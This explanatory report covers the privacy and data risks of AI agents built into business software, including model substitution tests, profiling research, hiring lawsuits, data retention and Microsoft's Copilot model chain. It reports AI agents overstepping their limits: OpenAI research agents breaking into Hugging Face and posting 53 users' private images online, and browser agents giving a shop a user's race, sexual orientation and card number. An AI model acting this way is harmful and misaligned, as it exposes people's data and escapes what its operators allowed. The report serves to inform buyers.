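The available models also change. In July 2026, Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* told administrators that Copilot could now use models that OpenAI runs itself, starting with GPT-5.6. The setting was off at first. ChangePilot's *OpenAI as a Copilot subprocessor*, a blog post from a company that sells software for tracking such changes, says that the setting turned on automatically on 24 July and that users saw no difference on screen. The notice to administrators doesn't show the account manager which model wrote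 the answer in front of her, and a change of operator may also change where the firm's data goes.

Other changes come without notice. Chauvin and colleagues looked for them in the model services that embedded agents depend on, tracking 189 endpoints (the addresses at which software calls a particular model) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and requested one token, which is a word or piece of a word. They also requested the log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token. Because these numbers vary between requests, the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal variation.

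The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or a little under one per year for each endpoint tracked. Thirty-four affected models whose weights are public, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

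The method can't identify what caused a change, because new hardware, a reworded hidden instruction and a different model may all look alike. It also requires log probabilities, which were available from 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It finds prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that a small change in the model shifts how often each appears.

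### Testing for a substitute

A provider could also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models in countries where the makers don't sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 reseller endpoints, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The study excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so its findings aren't evidence that established business vendors do the same.

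Cai and colleagues examined how an outsider might detect that a model has been substituted. They focused especially on quantised models, which are compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely and cost less to run.

| Test | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Often the model family | It rarely gives the size or version, and a hidden instruction can supply a false name |
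| Train a classifier on writing style | Which of several different models wrote a text | It does no better than guessing on a quantised copy |
| Compare many answers statistically with a trusted copy's | That two services behave differently | It misses a quantised copy that handles only 20% of requests, and differences in software can cause false alarms |
| Set standard exam questions | A large drop in ability | Quantised copies score almost the same, and a provider can send known questions to the genuine model |
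| Compare log probabilities | Even small differences from a reference copy | The provider must release them, and the tester needs the model's weights |
| Run the model in secure hardware that certifies what it runs | That the named model produced the output | The provider has to install it |

Of these, only a certificate from secure hardware comes close to proof. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, the secure hardware reduced the amount of text processed per second by less than 3%, so cost alone is a weak excuse for not offering it. The buyer would still need to trust the chip maker and have a way to check which model the certificate refers to.

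Tests that use only text have improved since then. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model makes simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ even between closely related models. The researchers ask five questions 50 times each and compare the spread of answers with a stored record from a trusted source. Across 16 current models, the test clearly separated genuine services from complete substitutes in nearly every pairing. It cost less than five cents in each of the four cases for which the researchers calculated the cost.

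A dishonest provider trying to avoid detection would use a substitute model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely the advertised model would be to write each answer, then counts the answers that stand out. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted 10% of answers, using 200 requests. It wrongly flagged any honest provider at most 6.9% of the time. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, so the method can't check GPT, Claude or Gemini.

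Neither test transfers well to the distributor's sales agent, because both were designed for direct access to a model, which the distributor doesn't have. Miao and colleagues found that even a mild hidden instruction could trigger a false alarm, and they state that their test can't distinguish a different model from the same model with retrieval or tools added. An honest vendor's agent might therefore fail just because it uses hidden instructions, retrieval or tools.

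The distributor could still ask the agent the same questions every week, using a small set of documents that nobody edits, and watch for a shift in the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies the same idea to model services with a fixed set of ordinary prompts. A shift would give the distributor a reason to question the vendor, but the cause could be a change in the model, the instructions or the search.

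## What does the agent infer about people and companies?

The hotel had complained about its dishwashers but hadn't threatened to leave, so the "at risk" label in its customer record was the model's inference.

Supplied data is what somebody hands over on purpose, such as the delivery address on an order form. Observed data records what somebody did, for instance that the hotel paid its last invoice after 58 days. Inferred data is a conclusion that a person or program draws from other data, for instance that the hotel is short of cash. Anyone can check the 58 days against a bank statement, but the inference can be wrong even if every record behind it is correct.

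An agent can draw some inferences from a single text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on her commute. She never names her city, but hook turns suggest Melbourne. Other inferences require combining several unrelated sources, and Chen and colleagues treat these as a separate, deeper tier of privacy risk. They are also the hardest for a buyer to trace, because there is no single record to look for.

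### Scores, labels and embeddings

An inference can persist in the vendor's software in several forms. Products differ, but this is what a buyer can normally expect:

| Form | Example | Inspect | Export | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 81% likely to leave | Only if the vendor displays it | With the customer record, if displayed | The buyer can clear the field, but the agent may recalculate it |
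| Label | "At risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from copies in other systems |
| Summary | "Loyal customer, increasingly impatient" | Yes, if it appears on the record | Usually, as text | Yes, until the agent writes another |
| Memory entry | "Expects generous treatment" | Only if the product lists its memories | Sometimes | One at a time if listed, otherwise by resetting the memory |
| Embedding | A vector computed from the hotel's e-mails | No | Rarely, and a person couldn't read it | Indirectly, by deleting the source text and waiting for the index to update |

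A label is easy to find but explains little about why the agent added it. The account manager can see "at risk" and delete it, but she can't see the model call that contained the reason. If nothing else changes, the agent may add the label again after the next complaint.

An embedding is a vector like those in the agent's search index. A program can draw conclusions from it, although the embedding isn't itself a conclusion. If the hotel's messages have vectors close to those of customers who later left, the program can raise the hotel's score without any readable record of why.

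### Short of cash, or off sick

Suppose the agent can read staff calendars as well as e-mail. The hotel's manager e-mails to ask whether the distributor could split the next order into two invoices. The calendar shows that he has postponed the yearly purchasing meeting twice, and the order records show that the hotel has stopped buying new machines and started buying spare parts. The agent could infer from these records that the hotel has money trouble, even though no one has written this in any of them.

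An invented example shows how such clues combine. Say 5% of the distributor's customers are short of cash. These customers are four times as likely as others to ask for split invoices, three times as likely to postpone meetings and three times as likely to switch to spare parts. No single clue raises the probability that a customer is short of cash above 18%. Together, the three clues multiply the odds by 36, from 1:19 to 36:19, or a probability of about 65%.

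A language model doesn't do this sum, but it can reach a similar conclusion from the same clues. The sum is also valid only if the clues are independent. Building work that closed a wing of the hotel could explain all three, even if the hotel has plenty of money. The agent could still label the hotel a poor credit risk, and the distributor might then demand payment in advance.

The same access lets the agent draw conclusions about staff. One sales representative has blocked out every second Tuesday as "private". A colleague takes her calls on the following Wednesdays, and she has asked to skip the autumn trade fair. When her manager asks the agent to plan customer visits, it suggests avoiding those Wednesdays "because of her treatment". She may be ill, or she may be taking evening classes and sleeping late the next day. If she is ill, the agent has revealed to her manager an illness she had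 chosen not to disclose.

EU law restricts the use of health data especially tightly, and this protection can extend to deduced facts. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice applied the same protection to the name of a person's partner because it could reveal that person's sexual orientation.

### From Reddit comments to agent memory

In the best-known early experiment, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to infer personal attributes from what people had written online. According to a survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), they gave the models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles, which had been labelled by hand with eight attributes, including age, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. The survey points out that people can make such inferences too, so the risk already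 existed and the models mainly made the inferences faster and cheaper. Reddit users also write about themselves more freely than most people do in business e-mail.

The researchers in that experiment supplied the text, but Chen and colleagues built an agent that finds its own. It typically starts with only a full name and an employer or university, then searches public sources and combines the results into a profile. They report that more than 90% of the facts were accurate, and that a profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. Nearly one fact in ten could still be wrong, and a company that bought such a profile couldn't easily tell which.

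Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested a problem closer to that of the sales representative's Tuesdays. They wrote 288 fictional cases in which a sensitive fact follows from a person's whole history with an agent but not from any single session. For example, a user asks the agent to note an appointment, later mentions the booking code, and then comes across a directory that lists the code under a counselling programme. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list. The researchers told the model not to volunteer private facts and checked whether its answer revealed the service, place and date together.

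The tests covered six memory systems with one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Depending on the memory system, the model revealed the complete fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When it received the full history instead of stored memories, the rate rose to 22.9%. Without any history, it never revealed the fact.

A larger model might connect more of the clues or be better at not mentioning them, so the rates may not apply to current commercial agents. The rates also cover only what the model wrote, so they would miss cases where an agent inferred that someone was in counselling and treated them differently without mentioning it.

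In some cases, Yang and colleagues also removed the clues that connected the sessions. This could change whether the model revealed the full fact, even though all the sensitive details were still visible. A buyer that searched an agent's memory for words such as "illness" could therefore miss the entries that matter, such as a date and a booking code.

### Audits of browser assistants

Researchers have also tested commercial products, mainly ones for consumers. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (*Big Help or Big Brother?*, 2025) audited ten popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions. They invented a user who lived in Beverly Hills, was born in 1989, was about to become a father, owned a $100 million mansion and liked polo. They revealed these facts to each assistant, then asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user was rich. When the facts came up in searches, four of the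 ten assistants answered all five questions correctly and could still do so in a new context. Two showed no strong signs of profiling.

This tested memory more than inference, because the researchers had practically told the assistants the answers. Two of the four, Monica and Sider, also answered yes to two of the five questions in the control runs, so some of their correct answers may have been guesses. The evidence on data collection is firmer, because the researchers captured the network traffic. An assistant called Merlin collected what the user typed into web forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's website.

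Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, applied 15 measurements to eight agents that can operate a browser and counted 30 privacy problems. Seven were counted only because the model ran on somebody else's servers. The study tested whether agents pass on what they know about a user, but it didn't test inference. The researchers invented a woman called Sarah and sent each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a website that asked for personal details.

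Three of the eight agents gave the website facts from an earlier conversation. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Browserbase's Director told a shoe shop the user's race and sexual orientation, and Director gave it the user's credit card number too. Director also kept data from earlier browsing sessions without telling users or letting them delete it. The tests date from autumn 2025, and the products may well have changed since.

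These findings apply only partly to business products. A business vendor usually has a contract that limits how it uses customer data, so the evidence about advertising trackers may not apply. The risk from stored memory does apply, and an embedded agent often has richer data, including years of e-mails and invoices. The people concerned also have less say than the consumer who installed the browser assistant, because neither the hotel's manager nor the sales representative chose the distributor's agent.

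Vekaria and colleagues could watch the traffic leaving their own browser. The distributor can't do this with an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, but it could copy the other half of their method by creating a fictitious customer, spreading clues across a few e-mails and orders, and asking the agent about that customer a month later. If the agent connected the clues, the distributor would know that the agent can combine those sources. If it didn't, the vendor might still hold a profile that the agent hadn't used.

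### The case against Eightfold

Hidden inferences have already led to lawsuits over hiring. Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job applicants for large employers. In January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in a California state court. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product management, had applied to PayPal and other companies that use the software and never got an interview. Bhaumik had applied for several jobs at Microsoft, including one in responsible AI.

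The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* against Eightfold alleges that the company builds a profile of each applicant that the applicant never sees. According to the complaint, the profile combines the application with the employer's records, outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and Eightfold's own data on other applicants. Employers then receive a "Match Score" from 0 to 5.

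The complaint uses a blog post by an Eightfold engineer to explain the score. The software turns the CV and the job description into embeddings, then adds features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and the chance that they would join a company like the one hiring. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a score. Checking their CV for mistakes would not show an applicant what the software had predicted about their next job.

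Some of the complaint's other allegations are less certain. It alleges only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected the plaintiffs' social media profiles, location data and cookies, meaning the lawyers don't claim direct knowledge. It also points to Eightfold's privacy policy, which mentions inferences about applicants' attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. That passage closely follows California's legal definition of personal information, so it may show only that Eightfold's lawyers copied the statute's list.

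Eightfold denies the central claim. Its spokesman said that the company doesn't scrape social media or web histories and uses only data from candidates and its customers, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). The company also said that candidates can view and correct errors, though the article doesn't make clear whether they can see the score. Nobody disputes that the software produces a score from zero to five (Fortune, 2026).

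The legal question is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau or a background-check company. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires such agencies to let people see and dispute the reports about them. In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold argued that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses what applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). An opinion piece, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, similarly argues that a company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it.

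The comparison with a database is weak if the complaint is accurate, because a database doesn't predict whom an employer should hire. But the plaintiffs support their reading of the Act with 2024 guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, and FindLaw reports that the Trump administration rescinded that guidance in May 2025.

The case is now in federal court in northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The court cancelled an August hearing and chose to decide the motion on the written arguments. It had not ruled by early autumn, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*.

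A separate case accuses Workday, which also sells hiring software, of discrimination. The plaintiffs argue that gaps in employment can act as proxies (Hill, 2026, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*). Workday denies the claims. In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California's discrimination law to go ahead (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Even if the Workday plaintiffs win completely, applicants wouldn't necessarily gain the right to see their scores, which is what the Eightfold plaintiffs want.

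### The right to see an inference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, including opinions and assessments about them. The sales representative could therefore ask for the agent's guess about her health. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so the hotel couldn't ask for its "at risk" label, but its manager could ask what the agent had noted about him personally.

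The GDPR has extra rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as rejecting a job application. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

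In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. British courts may take both rulings into account but are not bound by them.

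California's privacy law also counts inferences as personal data when a business uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, including those they generated themselves, but needn't reveal the trade secrets behind them. From January 2027, if a business covered by the law lets software largely replace human judgement in decisions such as hiring, it must also explain the software's logic and the outcome to affected people who ask.

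A buyer can comply only if it has the information. Suppose the sales representative asks the distributor for everything the agent has inferred about her. The distributor normally has a month to answer. It can search its e-mails and find the sentence about her treatment. But if the product doesn't list its memories, the distributor can't tell whether the agent stored the same guess there or explain how the agent arrived at it, so it might send her an incomplete answer in good faith.

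She may not be able to get the answer from the vendor either. SCHUFA produced scores as its own business, so it owed people an explanation directly. If the distributor's vendor is only a processor, the distributor is still responsible for answering, though the vendor has to help. Employers in the US could face the same difficulty if the Eightfold plaintiffs win. According to ZwillGen, employers might then have to notify applicants before rejecting them because of a score, but as Mondaq points out, they can't disclose a score that the vendor doesn't share with them.

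### Used once, then discarded

An inference that an agent uses for one answer and then discards should do less harm than a stored profile, because nobody can steal the inference later or use it against the person in a later decision. If the model guesses that the hotel's manager is annoyed, it can write a more apologetic reply, but few people would want the distributor to keep a record of his moods.

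Even after an inference is deleted, the agent can make it again as long as it has the records. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model revealed more when it read the raw history than when it used stored memories, so deleting the memories alone would not have removed the risk. The vendor may also keep the inference in a log after the agent has finished with it.

An inference can also have effects that long outlast it. If software rejects an applicant because it predicts that they will soon leave, they don't get the job even if the prediction is later deleted. Deleting it might even make their position worse, because the employer could then no longer tell them what the prediction was, which they would need to challenge it, or check whether the software assessed other applicants in the same way.

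Whether to keep an inference should therefore depend on what the agent does with it. The distributor doesn't need to keep a guess about someone's mood that affected only the wording of a reply. If an inference changes a price, a credit limit or someone's chance of a job, the distributor should keep it with the decision for as long as the person can challenge that decision. The distributor can do this only if the vendor reveals the inference.

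## What happens to the data that the agent reads?

The e-mail thread containing the hotel's complaint about its dishwashers also includes a colleague's remark about her sick leave. Suppose she asks the distributor to delete that remark, and the account manager removes the whole thread from the mailbox. The agent has already read the thread, so the text may also have reached ten other places. Products differ, and the periods below are typical, not a particular vendor's terms.

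| Place | Who holds it | Why | How long | Does deleting the e-mail remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Vendor | To give the model the text | Seconds, unless the vendor logs it | No |
| Model call | Model provider | To produce the reply | Seconds, unless the provider stores it | No |
| Cache | Model provider | To avoid processing the same text twice | Minutes to a day | No |
| Abuse-monitoring store | Model provider | To detect misuse | Often 30 days, longer for flagged text | No |
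| Conversation history | Vendor, in the buyer's tenant | To let staff return to earlier exchanges | Until someone deletes it or the buyer's time limit expires | No |
| Agent memory | Vendor, in the buyer's tenant | To help with later tasks | Until someone deletes or resets it | No |
| Trace | Vendor | To find faults | Weeks or months | No |
| Search index | Vendor | To find the e-mail again | As long as the e-mail exists | Yes, once the index updates |
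| Feedback sample | Vendor or model provider | To study good and bad answers | Months or years | No |
| Training set | The company that trains the model | To improve the model | Often years | No |

When a file is changed or deleted, normally only the search index changes with it, because the vendor builds the index to match the current files. The other copies were made during the agent's earlier work, and whoever holds them deletes them on a separate schedule. Copies in the agent's memory are easy to overlook because they may be paraphrased. A search for a colleague's exact words would miss a note such as "account team short-staffed through illness".

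Training is the hardest use to undo. A company can delete the thread from its training set, but this doesn't change a model it has already trained. To be sure of removing the thread's influence, the company would usually have to retrain the model without it.

The buyer can manage some of these copies itself. For example, Microsoft stores Copilot's conversation history with the customer's other content, and the customer's administrators can search the history and decide how long to keep it. Buyers rarely have this much control over the copies a model provider keeps.

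Deleting the trace quickly also has a drawback, because the distributor might need it if the hotel disputed its credit note. The vendor could black out the remark about sick leave and keep the rest of the trace until a dispute became unlikely.

### Four uses of one e-mail

Contracts often allow a vendor to use customer data to "provide and improve" its service. That phrase can cover four activities that affect the customer in different ways:

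- Delivering the service: the agent reads the thread and replies to the hotel.
- Security monitoring: software scans the text for signs of misuse, such as a stolen password or an attempt to write malware, and a person may read what it flags.
- Product improvement: the vendor's engineers study a sample of credit notes and rewrite the agent's instructions.
- Model training: a company uses the text to adjust the model itself, which may then affect its answers to other customers.

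A vendor's promise about one of these uses doesn't cover the others. For example, a vendor that never trains a model on customer data may still let its engineers read about the colleague's sick leave.

Even fairly careful documentation can leave it unclear how data may be used. Microsoft lets its sub-processors use data only for the services it hired them to perform, but those services can include support for "building product features" and troubleshooting, as well as answering the customer's requests. Microsoft doesn't describe this work as training, and it may involve very little customer text. A buyer that wanted its data used only to answer its own requests would still have to ask Microsoft about these other uses.

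Microsoft doesn't use customer data from Copilot to train "generative AI foundation models", according to *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026). Foundation models are the large, general models behind products like Copilot. The statement doesn't mention smaller models, such as one that ranks search results. This omission isn't evidence that Microsoft trains such models on customer data, but the quoted words alone don't rule it out.

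### Business accounts and personal accounts

The large AI companies generally don't train on a business's data unless the business agrees, but they do train on a consumer's conversations unless the consumer objects. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* explains the consumer settings, which the table compares with the business terms.

| Company | Business customers | Consumers |
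|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No training unless an administrator opts in | Training unless the user opts out, which affects only later conversations |
| Anthropic | No training without explicit permission | Training unless the user opts out, which also cuts storage of new chats from five years to 30 days |
| Google | No training without the customer's permission, under Google Cloud's terms | Training unless the user turns off saved activity |

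Meta also trains on consumers' conversations by default, but its opt-out covers earlier conversations as well as later ones.

These differences affect companies whose staff use their own accounts. If the account manager pastes the hotel's thread into her personal ChatGPT account to polish a reply, OpenAI's consumer terms apply, even if the distributor has a business contract with OpenAI. Even if she has opted out of training, rating a reply can let OpenAI train on that conversation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Сбой ИИ-агентов OpenAI*. Google makes a similar exception for feedback on Gemini.

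### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Under zero data retention, a model provider analyses prompts and replies as they pass through and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains. This covers only the provider's copies, so a software vendor could truthfully advertise that its model provider retains nothing and still keep the hotel's thread for years in its own conversation history, agent memory and traces.

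The arrangement may also cover only some of a provider's models. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. It began keeping their prompts and replies for 30 days, and flagged material for up to two years, The Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so a company that scanned each exchange and immediately deleted it would miss the pattern. This is a reasonable argument for keeping data for some time, but Help Net Security points out that Anthropic did not argue that it had to be 30 days.

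Many business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention policy. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 over the policy, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced zero data retention for its own customers in August. Anthropic then temporarily restored zero data retention for eligible customers on Fable 5 and 5.1 while it finished a replacement, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

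Anthropic began rolling out the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in late November. A business customer still has to keep the data for 30 days, but in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. The cloud service occasionally runs Anthropic's software for about 15 minutes to scan the stored data. If the software finds a possible problem, it sends the details to the customer and an alert to Anthropic, which doesn't get access to the data, according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The headline's "zero" is misleading, because the data is still kept for 30 days, by the customer instead of Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the system, the older 30-day rule still applied to non-enterprise customers, as Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* noted.

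With an embedded agent, Anthropic's customer is the software vendor. The distributor's e-mails could therefore end up in the vendor's cloud account, under the vendor's keys, and any alert about them would go to the vendor's security staff. The distributor would have one fewer company to worry about, but it would not be able to see any more of what happens to the data.

### Claude inside Copilot

Every company that receives the thread may pass it to another. The distributor hires the customer-records vendor, the vendor pays a model provider, and the model provider may rent computers from a cloud company. The distributor has a contract only with the vendor, which is supposed to impose matching duties on the model provider.

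Microsoft's use of Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot shows how such a chain can change while the product keeps its name. Microsoft divides the models in its services into three groups. It runs some itself, so the data doesn't leave Microsoft. Sub-processors run others under Microsoft's terms. Independent processors run the rest under their own terms, so Microsoft's data protection agreement doesn't apply.

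Anthropic started as an independent processor. In September 2025, a customer that turned on Claude was sending its data outside Microsoft's environments and audit controls, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025). Anthropic became a sub-processor in January 2026. The defaults changed again in May, and Microsoft plans another change for 9 December:

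| Date | Whose terms apply | Default setting | Where Claude processes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic's | Off | Outside Microsoft's environments |
| January 2026 | Microsoft's | On in most regions, off in the EU, EFTA and the UK | Outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary |
| May 2026 | Microsoft's | On for many EU, EFTA and UK customers, but only in Office apps such as Excel | Outside the EU Data Boundary |
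| 9 December 2026 | Microsoft's | On across Copilot in the EU and EFTA | Inside the EU Data Boundary for EU and EFTA customers |

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA, a free-trade group that includes Norway and Switzerland. Anthropic was a Microsoft sub-processor, but the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Copilot data still went to Anthropic's data centres, which were mostly in the United States. The firm advised companies with unanswered questions to turn Claude off.

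The coming change was hard to follow, even for an attentive administrator. On 5 November, Lamanna announced Claude's move into the EU boundary and described it as off by default in the region. By 14 November, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn it on for every customer there that hadn't made a choice. Microsoft is also retiring the option that limits Claude to the Office apps. Customers with that setting will move to full access for all users unless they choose otherwise before 9 December, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). A firm that deliberately kept Claude out of its chats could therefore have it turned on there if nobody reads the notice.

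The Claude models in Copilot don't all have the same data terms. Anthropic requires data retention for advanced models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Topedia Blog, Anthropic stores that data itself and Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover it. These models have a separate switch, which is off by default. An employee might reasonably think of all the models as "Claude in Copilot", but the contract that protects the data depends on which model is used.

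The EU boundary has exceptions too. When European data centres are busy, Microsoft can send Copilot requests to the US, Canada or Australia under a setting called flex routing. Microsoft turned it on for existing customers in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature*. Encryption protects the data in transit, but the model has to process it in readable form. An administrator can also turn flex routing off.

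This summer, Copilot added models that OpenAI runs itself, which also changed where Copilot requests can go (Berry, 2026, *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile*). A buyer that checked where its data went in spring 2026 would need to check again.

Microsoft publishes a list of its sub-processors, and customers can subscribe to notices of changes. This helps Microsoft's direct customers. If the distributor's customer-records vendor built its agent on Microsoft's services, the vendor would receive the notice and would have to tell the distributor.

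### Fifty-three cases of leaked images

A company's agents can expose consumer data after the company has collected it for training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing its agents' activity. On 25 September, it disclosed in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The vast majority of the data had nothing to do with users, according to Clubic's *OpenAI : des images privées d’utilisateurs envoyées par erreur sur des sites tiers*. But in 53 cases, the agents had taken images that people had given to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites.

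The links were unlisted, so search engines didn't show them, but anyone with the address could open the image. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data". By the time of the disclosure, the hosting companies had removed most of the images at OpenAI's request, and it was trying to get the rest taken down. OpenAI said the agents had posted the images before it introduced new safeguards in August.

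OpenAI did not reveal exactly when the agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people. The number of images is also uncertain. Most reports gave it as 53, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) pointed out that a single case might involve several images from one user.

The images came from users who hadn't opted out of training. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI excludes data from business accounts by default, so a company's images could have been in this training data only if its administrator had opted in. The same default applies to data from software that calls OpenAI's models directly, which is how a vendor's embedded agent would normally use them.

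OpenAI said it couldn't identify the users whose 53 images its agents had leaked, because "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from "reassociating" the images with them (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*, 2026). Before training on user data, the company separates each item from the user's account and runs a filter that removes names, contact details and account numbers (Constantin, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, 2026). This protects users if the data leaks, but it also prevents the company from warning them.

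Anonymisation works least well for photographs. A filter can delete a name from a caption, but a face or a house number may still identify someone. A neighbour who opened the link might recognise a person whom OpenAI had no way to contact. Constantin notes that people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that its anonymised data may still contain personal details.

OpenAI could have notified the users if it had kept a list linking each image to an account, but a thief or a court order could have exposed the list, and employees could have used it to undo the anonymity. As a compromise, OpenAI could calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from each leaked image and let users compare their own pictures with the codes on their own devices, so that it wouldn't learn who they were. This would be better than no warning, but it would help only people who had heard about the leak and still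 had the picture.

Excluding business data from training wouldn't prevent every leak of this kind. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at Transluce, told Mills that an agent with access to sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out a business user's instruction. The distributor's sales agent has such access whenever it opens the mailbox.

### Is the vendor a third party?

The US lawsuit *Ambriz v. Google* concerns whether a vendor could violate wiretapping law through what it is able to do with its customers' data. The plaintiffs had phoned the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu, which used Google's call-centre software. They allege that Google's AI listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the staff without the callers' consent.

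California's Invasion of Privacy Act forbids an outsider to listen in on a call without the consent of everyone on it. A company can't eavesdrop on its own call, so the case depends on whether Google counts as an outsider or as part of Verizon's side of the conversation. The plaintiffs argue that Google is an outsider because, unlike a tape recorder, it could use the calls for its own benefit by improving its AI models. On their view, this is true even if Google never used the calls that way.

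Google replied that it only supplied a tool that its customers used. It also argued that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that it actually used their calls for its own purposes, and that its terms forbid it to train models on customer data without the customer's permission.

In February 2025, federal judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She held that, at that stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. She did not decide whether Google had broken the law. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether capability is enough, and some have required evidence that the vendor actually used the data for itself.

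Callers have no contract with Google and can't inspect what it does with a recording, which helps justify the capability test even though it can seem harsh on a vendor that keeps its promises. The test also gives vendors a reason to give up the ability to use the data, for instance by letting the customer hold the only encryption keys. The outcome also matters to buyers, because the Act covers anyone who helps an outsider listen in.

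### Checking a promise not to train

A buyer can verify that a vendor has made the promise by reading the contract, looking at the settings in the administrator's console and checking the list of sub-processors. Sometimes it can also confirm a retention setting. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, customers who call OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud can check in the Azure portal whether zero data retention applies, but the same check isn't enough to confirm this for Copilot, which works differently.

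These checks show what the vendor has agreed to and switched on, but not whether an engineer copied a sample of e-mails or whether a sub-processor deleted its copies on time. An outside auditor can test the vendor's procedures. The buyer should ask whether the audit covered the training data, because a general security audit may not.

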